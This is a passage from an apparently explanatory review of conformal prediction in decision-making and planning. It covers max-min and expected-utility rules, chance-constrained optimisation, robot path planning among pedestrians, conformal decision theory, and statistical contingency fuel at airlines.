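*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable. One loss in its experiments, like the depot's, ignores errors up to a threshold. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve the choice of margin while assuming only exchangeability and bounded, monotone losses.

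The depot can't use the same procedure to limit its total cost, because a larger margin reduces lateness but adds idle time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise with the margin, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to *B*, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) drops the requirement of a monotone loss and instead requires stability, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case has little effect on the result.

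A planner who cares mainly about bad days can set a target for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In the worst 10% of the depot's runs, vans were about 8 minutes late on average with the pooled margin and 2.5 minutes late with the margin by case. Limiting average lateness across all runs also limits expected shortfall, though loosely. If vans are at most 2 minutes late on average, the worst 10% of runs can average at most 20 minutes late, because lateness is never negative in the other runs.

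### Acting on the worst outcome in a set

Many decisions are choices between distinct actions. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study a planner who sees a prediction set, which is a list or range of outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − *α*. They recommend the max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst result over the outcomes in the set is best.

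If a van run has a prediction interval of 35 to 65 minutes and each late minute costs 9 times as much as an idle one, a planner using the max-min rule books 62 minutes. As long as the run time falls within the interval, the van can be at most 3 minutes late or 27 minutes early, and those two outcomes cost the same.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max-min rule is optimal for a planner who wants the highest value at risk, the level of utility that a decision reaches with probability 1 − *α*. If the planner knows only that the sets have the right coverage, no other rule has a better worst case. They also prove that a planner who knew the full distribution of outcomes could do no better on this objective than to apply the max-min rule to suitably designed sets. Because the design depends on the planner's utilities, two planners may need different sets.

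A planner who wants the best average result needs probabilities instead. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that for such a planner, the best use of a calibrated forecast is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Their experiment with chest X-rays shows how the two approaches differ. These are some of the utilities they used:

| Action | Patient is healthy | Patient has COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
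| No action | 10 | 0 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 8 |

If the prediction set contains both conditions, testing is the max-min choice because its worst possible utility is 4, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But if the patient has a 90% chance of being healthy, doing nothing has an expected utility of 9 and testing has 4.4. Of these two actions, testing has the higher expected utility only when the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%.

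In the full experiment, which had four conditions and four actions, maximising expected utility meant taking no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. The max-min method, with a 2% miss rate, reduced this to below 10%. Its average utility, by the study's own utility table, was lower than the expected-utility rule's, though by less than 5%. If the table understates the harm of leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated, the planner could also correct the table.

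#### Losses outside the set

The max-min rule ignores what happens when the outcome falls outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that even a rare miss can dominate the expected loss if it is catastrophic. For an action whose worst loss is *L*_in inside the set and *L*_out outside it, they show that the highest expected loss consistent with the coverage is

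*L*_in + *α* × max(*L*_out − *L*_in, 0).

They recommend the action that minimises this amount. In one version of the X-ray problem, they multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. Taking no action then has a loss of 0 for a healthy patient and up to 100 for a sick one, while testing has a loss of 6 for a healthy patient and at most 3 for a sick one. If the prediction set contains only "healthy", the max-min rule always selects no action. Under the formula, the loss is 100*α* for no action and 6 for testing, so testing is better once the miss rate *α* exceeds 6%.

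In Wang and Dobriban's tests, the two approaches had similar worst-case losses with the original costs. With the higher costs, the max-min method's losses rose sharply as the miss rate grew, while their method stayed stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. The tests used ordinary conformal sets, but the derivation assumes that coverage holds for every kind of case, which finite data can't guarantee. It also assumes a finite *L*_out, because coverage alone doesn't limit the expected cost if there is no limit to how late a van can be.

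#### Guarantees for each action

An overall guarantee can hide failures in the cases where the planner chooses a rare but dangerous action, such as surgery, just as average coverage can hide failures on storm days. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) therefore require the target coverage separately for each action, among the cases in which the planner chooses it. Their method needs a finite list of actions, so a depot would have to choose among, say, slots of 45, 55 and 65 minutes.

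If the action changes the outcome, as the choice of route changes travel time, the planner needs a separate prediction set for each action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min rule to this case.

### Acting on a full distribution

Conformal methods can also produce a full distribution. Vovk and Bendtsen (2017), in *Conformal predictive decision making*, calculate the utility that each possible decision would have had in every past case. They turn each decision's utilities into a predictive distribution for the new case and choose the decision with the highest average predicted utility.

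Vovk and Bendtsen tested their method on decisions about whether to eat mushrooms. Eating an edible mushroom had a utility of 1 and eating a poisonous one −10, while leaving a mushroom had a utility of 0 if it was edible and 1 if it was poisonous. With these utilities, eating has the higher expected utility only if the mushroom has more than an 11 in 12 chance of being edible. The method did better than eating every mushroom that a simple model classified as edible, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew from 4 cases to 20 and the model improved. They prove that the method's decisions approach the best possible ones as data accumulate, but give no guarantee for its decisions in small samples.

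*Conformal Predictive Decision Making* (Lanngren, Toremark and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) later compared the approach with Bayesian decisions and decisions based on point predictions, using synthetic data. A version that updated after each case generally did worse than both alternatives, although it showed signs of coping better with noisy data and lopsided utilities. The inductive, or split, version consistently did better than both.

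The expected cost of a safety margin often depends most on rare outcomes, which have the least data. A shortfall with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of 10,000 adds 10 to the expected cost, but an estimate of that probability from 500 past cases would depend mostly on the model's assumptions. A 95% interval is much easier to check with 500 cases, but it doesn't show how much the remaining 5% of outcomes could cost.

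## Putting intervals into a planner

A calibrated bound improves a plan only if the planner uses it to decide which plans to allow. The usual way to do this is a chance constraint, a requirement that a plan must meet with at least a stated probability. For a plan *x* and an uncertain outcome *Y*,

Pr(*g*(*x*, *Y*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *g* is positive if the plan fails. At the depot, *x* could be the start of a van's next run, *Y* its return from the current one, and *g* = *Y* − *x* the delay. The depot doesn't know the distribution of *Y*, so optimisation software can't check the constraint directly.

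### From a bound to a chance constraint

The simplest solution is to replace *Y* with its upper bound *U* and require *g*(*x*, *U*) ≤ 0. If a later return never helps the plan, a plan that works for *U* also works for every return before *U*. The van returns by *U* with probability at least 1 − *α*, so the plan meets the chance constraint. The depot did this earlier when it booked 57 minutes for a run predicted to take 40.

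Robust optimisation applies the same idea to a whole prediction set and requires the plan to work for every outcome in it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach*, prove that such a plan meets the chance constraint if the set has coverage of at least 1 − *α*. They schedule a data centre that uses solar power, a battery and the grid, and can postpone some computing jobs by up to seven hours. Supply must cover demand in each hour with a stated probability. They predict solar output with CQR, and the lower end of each interval determines the schedule because only low output causes a shortage. The abstract reports savings of up to 6.65% in cost and 6.96% in carbon-based energy, compared with methods whose sets ignore conditions such as the weather, but the introduction gives these savings as 6.96% and 5.51%.

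The constraint limits the probability of a shortage given that day's conditions, but CQR guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all conditions. The argument therefore doesn't show that the constraint is met, and shortages could exceed the permitted rate in unsettled weather.

A planner can also keep the prediction and tighten the constraint by the conformal error. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, do this for a robot that has to avoid pedestrians. Let *c*(*x*, *Y*) be the robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian minus the required clearance, so that a safe plan has *c* ≥ 0. If the predicted position *Ŷ* is wrong by at most *C*, the distance is also wrong by at most *C*. The robot therefore accepts only plans with *c*(*x*, *Ŷ*) ≥ *C*, and

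*c*(*x*, *Y*) ≥ *c*(*x*, *Ŷ*) − ‖*Y* − *Ŷ*‖ ≥ *C* − *C* = 0

whenever the prediction error ‖*Y* − *Ŷ*‖ is at most *C*, which has probability at least 1 − *α*. With a required clearance of 0.5 metres and a conformal error of 0.3 metres, the path must stay 0.8 metres from the predicted position. If the constraint can change by up to *L* units for each unit of error, the planner tightens it by *LC*.

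### Covering every step of a plan

A robot's path may have 20 steps, each with its own prediction error. If the prediction region at each step had 95% coverage and the errors were independent, all 20 regions would contain the true values on only 36% of paths.

The standard correction is the union bound: the chance of at least one miss is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at 5% over 20 steps, the planner allows a 0.25% chance of a miss at each step. Each region then needs 99.75% coverage, which requires at least 399 calibration cases instead of the 19 needed for 95%. For normally distributed errors, a one-sided margin grows from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations.

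With independent errors, this adds almost no unnecessary margin, because the exact requirement would be 99.74%. But errors along a path usually persist. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly at step 5 is still away from the predicted position at step 6. Misses therefore cluster on a few paths, and the chance of at least one miss is well below the sum of the per-step miss probabilities.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the union bound by giving each path a single score:

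1. For each past path, divide the error at every step by a scale for that step. Later steps usually have larger scales.
2. Keep only the largest of these normalised errors.
3. Rank the largest errors of all the calibration paths and take the one in the usual conformal position, *Q*.
4. Around the prediction for each step, draw a region with a radius of *Q* times that step's scale.

If the largest normalised error on a new path is at most *Q*, every step lies inside its region. The rank argument only requires whole paths to be exchangeable, so errors within a path can depend on each other. Without scales, the first step would get a region as large as the last. The scales must come from separate data, and Cleaveland and colleagues choose them to minimise *Q*.

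They tested the method on simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, with a 95% target and 100 random splits of the data. The regions covered 95.6% of whole paths on average, compared with 99.5% for the union bound, and were much smaller. With 646 calibration paths, the union bound sets each region at the largest calibration error. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter over 25 steps, coverage was 95.3%, compared with 99.3% for the union bound. The regions shrank less than in the pedestrian test, probably because the errors had shorter tails, so the extreme quantiles used by the union bound were not as large.

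Yang and colleagues' schedule has no such joint guarantee. One version of their method guarantees coverage averaged over the hours, and the other guarantees coverage for each hour separately. If each of 24 hourly intervals had 95% coverage and their errors were independent, all 24 would contain the actual values on only 29% of days. An hourly guarantee may be enough if the operator can make up a shortage cheaply, but a robot needs every step of its path to be safe.

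### Adding up margins along a chain

Sometimes only the total matters. Suppose a delivery van's trip has four legs, and the error in each leg's predicted time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. A 95% margin for one leg is 13.2 minutes, and four of these add up to 52.6 minutes. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of only 16 minutes, because quick legs often offset slow ones. A 95% margin for the whole trip is then 26.3 minutes, half the sum of the separate margins. That sum would cover about 99.95% of trips.

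How much adding the margins overstates the total depends on how the errors are related. If one traffic jam delays all four legs equally, the separate margins add up to the right total. The sum can also be too small. If each leg independently has a 4% chance of a one-hour breakdown and otherwise runs on time, the 95% margin for each leg is zero, so the total margin is zero, but about 15% of trips have at least one breakdown.

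The depot can avoid all these cases by calibrating the total trip time. It scores each past trip by its actual total time minus its predicted total, ranks the scores, and uses the ranking to set one margin, which it adds to the predicted total for a new trip. If customers along the way also have deadlines, the depot can apply the largest-error method to the accumulated delay at each stop.

*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (Jang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds two margins in a simulation of an aircraft steering its probe into a basket towed by a tanker. The controller starts with an allowance of 0.389 metres to either side of the basket's centre. It subtracts 0.118 metres, calculated by split conformal prediction, for errors in the estimated position, and about 0.267 metres for disturbances to the aircraft and basket, which leaves only 0.003 metres. If the two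 errors were independent and combined like standard deviations, the controller would need to subtract only about 0.29 metres, leaving about 0.10.

| Margins used | Crossings within 0.30 m of the centre | Roll-command activity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34 of 50 | 0.22° |
| Position estimate only | 38 of 50 | 0.25° |
| Disturbances only | 43 of 50 | 0.33° |
| Both | 45 of 50 | 0.48° |

The tiny remaining target meant the aircraft had to make more corrections, but it didn't reduce accuracy, probably because it made the controller aim more precisely for the centre. The conformal margin's contribution is uncertain, since adding it to the disturbance margin changed the result by only two crossings. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration data aren't exchangeable, because many measurements came from the same seven flights.

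### A robot that replans among pedestrians

Lindemann and colleagues use model predictive control, in which a robot plans several steps ahead, makes only the first move and then plans again. Their method has two stages. Before the robot sets out:

1. Train a neural network to predict pedestrians' paths.
2. On separate calibration paths, measure the network's error for each time and each number of steps ahead.
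3. Use the union bound to set a conformal error *C* for each of these combinations.

Then, at every step of the trip:

1. Observe the pedestrians and predict their next positions.
2. Find the cheapest path that stays outside every tightened limit.
3. Make the first move and repeat.

Because the robot makes only the first move of each plan, the safety proof needs only the one-step-ahead regions to hold throughout the trip. The regions further ahead help the robot avoid moves that would leave it without a safe path later. The proof assumes that the software finds an acceptable path at every step.

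The robot can compare any number of paths without weakening the guarantee, because if the predicted regions all contain the pedestrians' actual positions, every path that avoids those regions is safe. This assumes that the pedestrians don't react to the robot.

The first test had three simulated pedestrians, 20 steps, 2,000 calibration paths and a 95% target. The regions contained the whole path in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%, which again shows how cautious the union bound is. Planning once at the start gave an average objective value of 414, based mainly on speed, where lower is better. Replanning reduced it to 367, because shorter-range predictions were more accurate and needed smaller regions.

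The second test used the CARLA driving simulator to put a self-driving car at a junction with four pedestrians. The car planned five seconds ahead and replanned twice a second for 30 seconds. A single plan for the whole trip was impossible because the prediction regions for later times were too large. With replanning, the car broke the clearance rule in 1 of 100 runs, within the permitted 5%.

However, that result doesn't confirm the full guarantee. The researchers had too few calibration paths to divide the 5% among all 60 steps of the trip, so they divided it among only 30. The union bound then guarantees 90% safety over the whole trip instead of 95%. They also used the smallest calibrated error for each number of steps ahead, and let the software relax the tightened limits when it would otherwise have found no path. Replanning and the conservative union bound probably contributed to the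 low violation rate.

### A learned constraint in an optimisation program

In many scheduling and design problems, the uncertain outcome depends on the plan itself. For example, Ovalle and colleagues designed a chemical reactor at the lowest cost. The software chose five quantities, including temperature and reactor size, and the product flow had to be at least 50. Their feasibility guarantee assumes that selection doesn't favour intervals that are too narrow.

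They used normalised errors, with one model, *ĥ*(*x*), for the flow and another, *û*(*x*), for the expected size of its error. With the conformal multiplier *Q*, the constraint becomes

*ĥ*(*x*) − *Q*·*û*(*x*) ≥ 50.

The software then solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Decision trees and some neural networks can be written exactly in this form. Since the planner calculates *Q* in advance, adding calibration cases doesn't make the optimisation problem larger.

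Ovalle and colleagues generated 1,000 noisy data points from a set of equations that served as the true reactor, and kept 20% for calibration. They then solved 100 problems with different costs and a target of 90% feasible designs. The conformal constraint reached the target with all four types of model they tried, while an unadjusted model never did. A rival method, which trains up to 50 models on resampled data and requires the design to be feasible according to most of them, came close to the target only with neural networks. With neural networks, the conformal designs had objective values about 7% worse than the rival's on average, but the software found them about 100 times faster.

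Their other problem was to choose the cheapest food basket from 25 commodities that met 12 nutritional requirements and that a model trained on past baskets predicted would be palatable enough. Only the conformal method reached 90% feasibility, and its costs were within about 1% of the others'. However, the test relied on another neural network to determine which baskets were truly palatable, because new baskets could not be tested directly.

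If the model is poor, the intervals may be so wide that no design satisfies the constraint. The user then has to improve the model, relax the constraint or accept a higher miss rate.

### When the plan changes the data

Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about pedestrians can fail when the robot comes too close. The depot could have a similar problem with its drivers. Suppose each extra minute in a slot makes a run half a minute longer. The depot has a 15-minute margin, finds that 17 minutes would have covered 90% of past runs, and changes to 17. Runs then take a minute longer, so the depot needs 18 minutes. Further recalibration gives 18.5, then 18.75, and the margin settles at 19. If each extra minute made runs a full minute longer, the required margin would rise by 2 minutes with each recalibration. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy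 Updates* (2025) addresses this feedback by updating the policy repeatedly and using a robust form of conformal prediction.

The plan also determines which outcomes the depot records. If the old planner chose partly at random, the depot can weight each past run by how much more likely the new planner is to make the same choice. But as with cancelled runs, weighting can't help with routes the old planner never chose.

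One response is to calibrate over many plans at once. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, do this for robots whose actual movements differ from their model's predictions. Each calibration problem consists of a map, a start and a goal. Its score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths over all plans that would succeed according to the model. They enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal by the conformal quantile of these scores, and give the tightened problem to any ordinary planner. The bound then holds for whichever plan the planner chooses.

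It isn't possible to run every plan, so calibration used ten plans for each of 100 problems. This weakens the guarantee, because a plan outside the ten could have a larger error. In simulations of a quadrotor drone with a learned model and random disturbances, about 80% of plans succeeded when the target was 30%, and all succeeded when it was 90%. Without tightening, about 55% of plans succeeded on the same problems.

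These rates exclude problems for which the planner found no plan, and such problems became more common as the target rose. The guarantee holds on average over all problems, so it is weaker for those with a plan. If the planner finds plans for 80% of problems at a 90% target, up to 12.5% of those plans could fail.

*When Environments Shift* deals with changes in how other vehicles or pedestrians behave. It assumes the robot can observe a quantity that tracks the change, such as traffic density. A generative neural network learns how prediction errors vary with this quantity. In new conditions, the network generates synthetic errors, and the planner uses them to calibrate a joint margin. The planner then adds an allowance for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

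The paper tested this in ten simulated traffic conditions, five of which the network hadn't seen in training, with a 90% coverage target. When the robot planned only once, margins calibrated in a single condition led to frequent collisions. Margins based on synthetic errors without the extra allowance also led to some collisions. With the allowance, coverage stayed at or above the target and there were almost no collisions. Generating the errors raised the time for each planning step from about 0.04 seconds to just under 0.5 seconds.

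The allowance is reliable only if it is at least as large as the real difference. Estimating that difference requires some data from the new conditions or similar ones. The paper also leaves reactions to the robot for future work, so its method wouldn't solve the depot's problem with its drivers.

### Adjusting the planner's caution from its losses

Conformal decision theory doesn't need a prediction interval. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the planner a single setting *λ* that makes its decisions bolder as it rises. After each decision the planner observes a loss *ℓ*ₜ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

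*λ*ₜ₊₁ = *λ*ₜ + *η*(*ε* − *ℓ*ₜ),

where *ε* is the target average loss and *η* the step size. This resembles the updates in adaptive conformal inference, but it responds to the harm a decision caused instead of whether an interval missed. A bad prediction about a pedestrian on the far side of a square changes nothing if it doesn't affect the robot's path.

The guarantee requires a sufficiently cautious setting, *λ*_safe. If the planner stays at or below it for *K* steps, the average loss over those steps must be no more than *ε*. Then after *t* ≥ *K* decisions,

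average loss ≤ *ε* + ((*λ*₁ − *λ*_safe)/*η* + *K*)/*t*.

If the planner starts 1 unit above *λ*_safe, with *η* = 0.1 and *K* = 5, the average loss can exceed its target by up to 15 percentage points after 100 decisions and by up to 1.5 points after 1,000. The proof uses only the losses that occurred, so it still holds if people react to the planner's decisions. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the same bound to several agents that make their own decisions.

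Prediction intervals always have a safe setting, because an infinite interval always contains the true value. A physical planner has no such guarantee, since even a robot that stops may be in someone's way. The planner's designers therefore need to know enough about the situation to show that a safe setting exists.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a video of pedestrians crossing a busy university junction. The robot had to cross the scene, and *λ* controlled the penalty for coming close to people. They compared the method with a planner that avoided prediction sets calibrated by ACI.

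| Planner | Time to cross | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for coming close | 8.6 s | yes |
| ACI, three step sizes | 24.7 to 27.2 s | yes, at every step size |
| Conformal decision theory, smallest step | 20.0 s | yes |
| Conformal decision theory, three larger steps | 16.2 to 17.4 s | none |
| Large constant penalty | never arrived | none |

After a bad prediction, ACI's sets sometimes grew so large that no path remained. The robot then stood still and pedestrians walked into it. The pedestrians were recordings that couldn't step aside, so the test may exaggerate the danger of stopping. It also used only one video, with the same start and goal each time.

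In another simulation, *λ* was the speed of a conveyor belt and the loss was the share of items a robot failed to grasp. Over 1,000 runs, the method kept the average failure rate within the 5% target and performed as well as a controller that knew the true failure rates. The method suits this kind of problem well because the controller makes many decisions and one missed item matters little.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that sets *λ* once, using conformal risk control on past cases. This requires the loss that each past case would have had at other settings of *λ*. The depot can calculate these losses from recorded run times if its drivers don't respond to their slots, but a robot would usually need a simulator. The version that updates after each decision doesn't need these losses, but it makes the planner more cautious only after losses occur, so it can't protect against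 a first collision.

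## Airline fuel and runway spacing

Airlines calculated safety margins from past errors long before they had machine learning. *Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations* (Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a major European airline that still calculates its spare fuel with a statistical model from 1986. Researchers have since tried quantile models for fuel and for the gaps between landing aircraft, but almost entirely on records of past flights.

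### The parts of a fuel load

EASA's *Draft Fuel Implementation Manual* (2025), a guide from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, explains how European airlines build up a fuel load:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Taxi and trip fuel | The planned flight |
| Contingency fuel | Unforeseen extra consumption |
| Alternate fuel | Diversion to another airport |
| Final reserve | 30 minutes of holding at 1,500 feet, for jets |
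| Additional fuel | Engine failure or loss of cabin pressure at the worst point of the route |
| Extra fuel | Delays the airline expects when it plans the flight |
| Discretionary fuel | Anything more the captain wants |

Contingency fuel is the safety margin added to the predicted trip fuel. The basic European rule sets a fixed buffer of 5% of trip fuel or enough fuel for five minutes of holding, whichever is more. If a flight is predicted to burn 6,000 kg and five minutes of holding takes 200 kg, the airline carries 300 kg of contingency fuel. If the trip takes only 3,000 kg, 5% is 150 kg, so the airline carries the 200 kg for holding instead.

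With approval, an airline can use a smaller margin. It can carry 3% if a suitable airport lies along the route, fuel for 20 minutes of flight, or an amount calculated from its own records. It can also plan a fuel check at a decision point along the route. The flight leaves with normal contingency fuel for a nearer airport, and continues past the decision point only if it has enough fuel for the rest of the trip plus 5%, with its reserves intact. These rules have applied since 30 October 2022, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2022/005/R* (2022).

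US rules for domestic flights require trip fuel, a 45-minute reserve and, in poor weather, fuel to reach an alternate airport. They don't require contingency fuel, which airlines add under their own policies.

### Statistical contingency fuel

Statistical contingency fuel is the margin an airline calculates from its records. In the version that EASA describes, the airline takes these steps:

1. For past flights on the same route with the same aircraft type, subtract the planned trip fuel from the fuel actually burned.
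2. Correct the differences for changes in take-off weight and for the performance of each aircraft. The airline may also give recent flights more weight.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the differences, using their mean and standard deviation.
4. Read off the chosen percentile, often the 90th, 95th or 99th, and carry at least that much, but never less than five minutes of holding.

An airline must record two years of data before it can use the method. After a miss, the aircraft starts to use its alternate or reserve fuel but is still far from running out of fuel.

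The margin depends on how variable the route is. In an EASA example, one flight needs a margin of 2,593 kg to cover 95% of past cases, while another needs only 1,334 kg. The margin also depends on the percentile. For normally distributed differences with a mean of zero, going from 95% to 99% coverage increases the margin by 41%.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority, in the CAA's *GM2 CAT.OP.MPA.181 Fuel or energy scheme*, gives an example of appropriate coverage levels:

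| Flight | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Under two hours, or without a suitable airport along the route | 99%, plus 3% of trip fuel |
| Over two hours, with such an airport | 99% |
| The same, with two usable runways and good weather at the destination | 90% |

The example allows more misses where a miss would do less harm. For short flights, it also keeps part of the fixed buffer on top of the calculated margin.

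Kang and Hansen (2017), in *Quantile Regression Based Estimation of Statistical Contingency Fuel*, list several weaknesses of the method, including that fuel differences may not be normally distributed, new routes have no records, and small samples give unreliable percentiles. With 30 past flights and a standard deviation of 9 minutes of fuel, the standard error of the 95th percentile is about 2.5 minutes even if the differences are normally distributed. The US airline they studied grouped flights only by route and departure hour, so its margins did not account for the aircraft type or the day's weather forecast.

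Their data suggest that how flights are grouped matters more than whether a normal distribution is assumed, at least at the 95% level. For each of eight aircraft types, a normal curve puts the 95th percentile within 0.6 minutes of its actual value, but that percentile ranges from 5.9 minutes for the Airbus A319 to 22.2 for the MD-88. Pooling these types on one route would give the A319 too much fuel and the MD-88 too little. The normal curve may fit worse on individual routes or at the 99th percentile, and Lothaller and colleagues report that it fails for some combinations of aircraft and route.

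### Quantile models at a US airline

Kang and Hansen replaced the normal curve with models that predict the 95% quantile directly. They began with 663,757 domestic flights between April 2012 and July 2013. After merging these with traffic and weather data, they had 335,394 flights with a recommendation from the airline's planning system and 31,261 without one. The models' inputs included aircraft type, distance, departure hour, past flight times and the weather forecast two hours before departure.

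They randomly split the flights that had recommendations, using 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The table compares each method's pinball loss with that of applying the same margin to every flight. It also gives the share of flights that would have used reserve fuel if dispatchers had loaded exactly the recommended amount.

| Method | Reduction in pinball loss | Flights using reserve fuel |
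|---|---|---|
| Airline's planning system | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| Linear quantile regression | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| Quantile forest | 23.5% | 1.3% |

A 95% quantile should miss on about 5% of flights, not 1.6%. The airline's minimum recommendation of 10 minutes probably explains some of the difference.

The linear model did almost as well as the others and is easy to read. A forecast of thunderstorms at the destination added 9.5 minutes to the margin, and low cloud added 5.3. All three models generally recommended more fuel than the airline's system in bad weather and less in good weather.

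If dispatchers had followed the quantile forest's predictions exactly, the airline would have saved about $24 million over 14 months, because planes burn less fuel when they carry less of it. But about 1.4% of flights would have used some reserve fuel, compared with 0.10% with the amounts dispatchers actually loaded. To bring the rate back to about 0.10%, Kang and Hansen had to add 15 minutes to every prediction, which reduced the saving to $8 million.

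The extra 15 minutes works like the constant correction in CQR, but Kang and Hansen chose it on the same test flights they used to estimate the savings. It also shows that dispatchers were in effect working to 99.9% coverage, so the 95% quantile was the wrong one to model. Because the flights were split randomly, the test flights came from the same months as the training flights, and the results don't show whether the margins would still be adequate the following year.

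Kang and Hansen's later paper, *Quantile Regression–Based Estimation of Dynamic Statistical Contingency Fuel* (2021), estimates savings of $19 million to $65 million a year for a major US airline. The airline would save only the lower amount if it kept its risk of using reserve fuel at the current level. In both papers, at least two thirds of the largest estimated saving comes from accepting more risk, and the rest comes from better predictions.

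### A later test at a European airline

Lothaller and colleagues used a stricter test, holding out later flights. Their data covered 537,057 short-haul and long-haul flights. They developed gradient-boosted quantile models on flights from January 2023 to December 2024 and tested them on 74,598 flights from January to April 2025. They compared these models with the airline's 1986 model, which fits a normal curve to two years of differences for each route and aircraft type. The airline chooses the coverage level for each flight based on the runways, forecast visibility and congestion at its destination.

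At matched safety, using one quantile level for all flights reduced the fuel burned to carry excess contingency fuel from 2,136,211 kg to 1,900,846 kg, or about 11%. The share of flights using alternate fuel fell by 0.03 percentage points. The airline saved about 3 kg of fuel per flight, worth about $232,000 in total over the four months, including its internal carbon price. A more cautious setting burned the same amount of fuel to carry the excess as before and reduced the number of flights using alternate fuel by 22.2%. The airline keeps the underlying rate confidential, so the number of flights this percentage represents is unknown.

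Lothaller and colleagues say that their method does not bring large fuel savings, because the old model already performs well. They expect more benefit from clearer recommendations that persuade pilots to carry less discretionary fuel.

#### How they chose the quantile

The researchers trained models at 25 quantile levels from 95.0% to 99.8%. To compare them with the old model, they chose the levels whose coverage on the holdout set itself was closest to the old model's. They applied no conformal correction.

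| Model | Nominal coverage | Coverage on the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 model | 90% | 96.72% |
| 1986 model | 95% | 97.82% |
| 1986 model | 99% | 99.39% |
| Quantile model | 97.8% | 96.72% |
| Quantile model | 98.8% | 98.04% |
| Quantile model | 99.8% | 99.46% |

The old model's safety margins were larger than its labels suggest, while those of the quantile models were too small. At a nominal 99.8%, misses were 2.7 times as common as they should have been. Overfitting, the change of season and the removal of outliers could all have contributed. The outliers that Lothaller and colleagues removed included some of the extreme flights that determine a high quantile.

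Chance explains little of the match between the two models, because with almost 75,000 independent flights, a miss rate of 2% has a standard error of only about 0.05 percentage points. But the airline couldn't have made the same choice in December 2024. A planner who wanted 98% coverage and trusted the nominal levels would have got about 97%, which means about 50% more misses than intended.

Calibrating on flights from late 2024 would have let the airline choose a level in advance, but that level might still have been wrong because autumn and January flights aren't exchangeable. Lothaller and colleagues suggest correcting each region separately in future work, because their models did worse on intercontinental flights than on European ones.

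#### A target that depends on dispatchers

No record says how much contingency fuel a flight needed, so Lothaller and colleagues had to calculate it. Apart from a correction for the cost of carrying fuel, their formula is

required contingency fuel = contingency fuel + discretionary fuel − fuel left above reserve and alternate.

The formula leaves out fuel that dispatchers add for expected weather or traffic. Suppose a flight carries 400 kg of contingency fuel, a dispatcher adds 300 kg for storms, and the flight burns 250 kg of extra fuel because of them. The aircraft lands with 450 kg above its reserve and alternate fuel. The formula gives 400 − 450 = −50 kg, as if the flight had needed no contingency fuel.

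A model trained on such flights gives the right margin only while dispatchers keep adding their 300 kg. If they come to trust the model and stop, it will recommend too little fuel for storms. Lothaller and colleagues acknowledge that required fuel may then be systematically underpredicted. The plan itself would cause this shift, even if the airline used the model as intended.

The model has another circular dependence. Its inputs include take-off weight and planned fuel from the flight plan, and both change with the amount of contingency fuel the model recommends.

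### Why dispatchers and pilots add fuel

*Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy article by Ryerson, Hansen and colleagues, examines the extra fuel carried on about 570,000 flights by a major US airline from June 2012 to May 2013. Three quarters of the flights carried at least 13 minutes more contingency fuel than was recommended for 99% coverage. Carrying that excess, along with fuel for alternate airports that the rules didn't require, used 1.04% of the fuel on a typical flight and cost the airline $51.7 million a year.

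The extra fuel that dispatchers add may be worth its cost. The article puts the direct cost of a diversion at about $25,000. The median flight burned 146 pounds of fuel to carry the excess, or about $70 worth at the price implied by the article's totals. The excess therefore pays for itself if it prevents one diversion in about every 360 flights. A 99% recommendation leaves one flight in 100 short of contingency fuel, so dispatchers are right to add fuel if more than about a quarter of those flights would otherwise divert. How many would divert depends on whether the airline lets its crews use part of the 45-minute reserve. Ryerson and colleagues found that virtually all flights landed without using the reserve, and they suggest that regulators explain when crews may use it.

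Dispatchers also have reason to doubt the recommendation itself, because it averages over past flights and they can see the day's forecast. EASA notes that a crew with a 95% margin may well ask whether their flight is one of those that will need more fuel. That question is sensible in fog or strong wind, because the 95% is only marginal coverage, which holds on average across flights but not necessarily in those conditions. According to the manual, discretionary fuel is appropriate in such conditions, and airlines should neither encourage nor discourage it.

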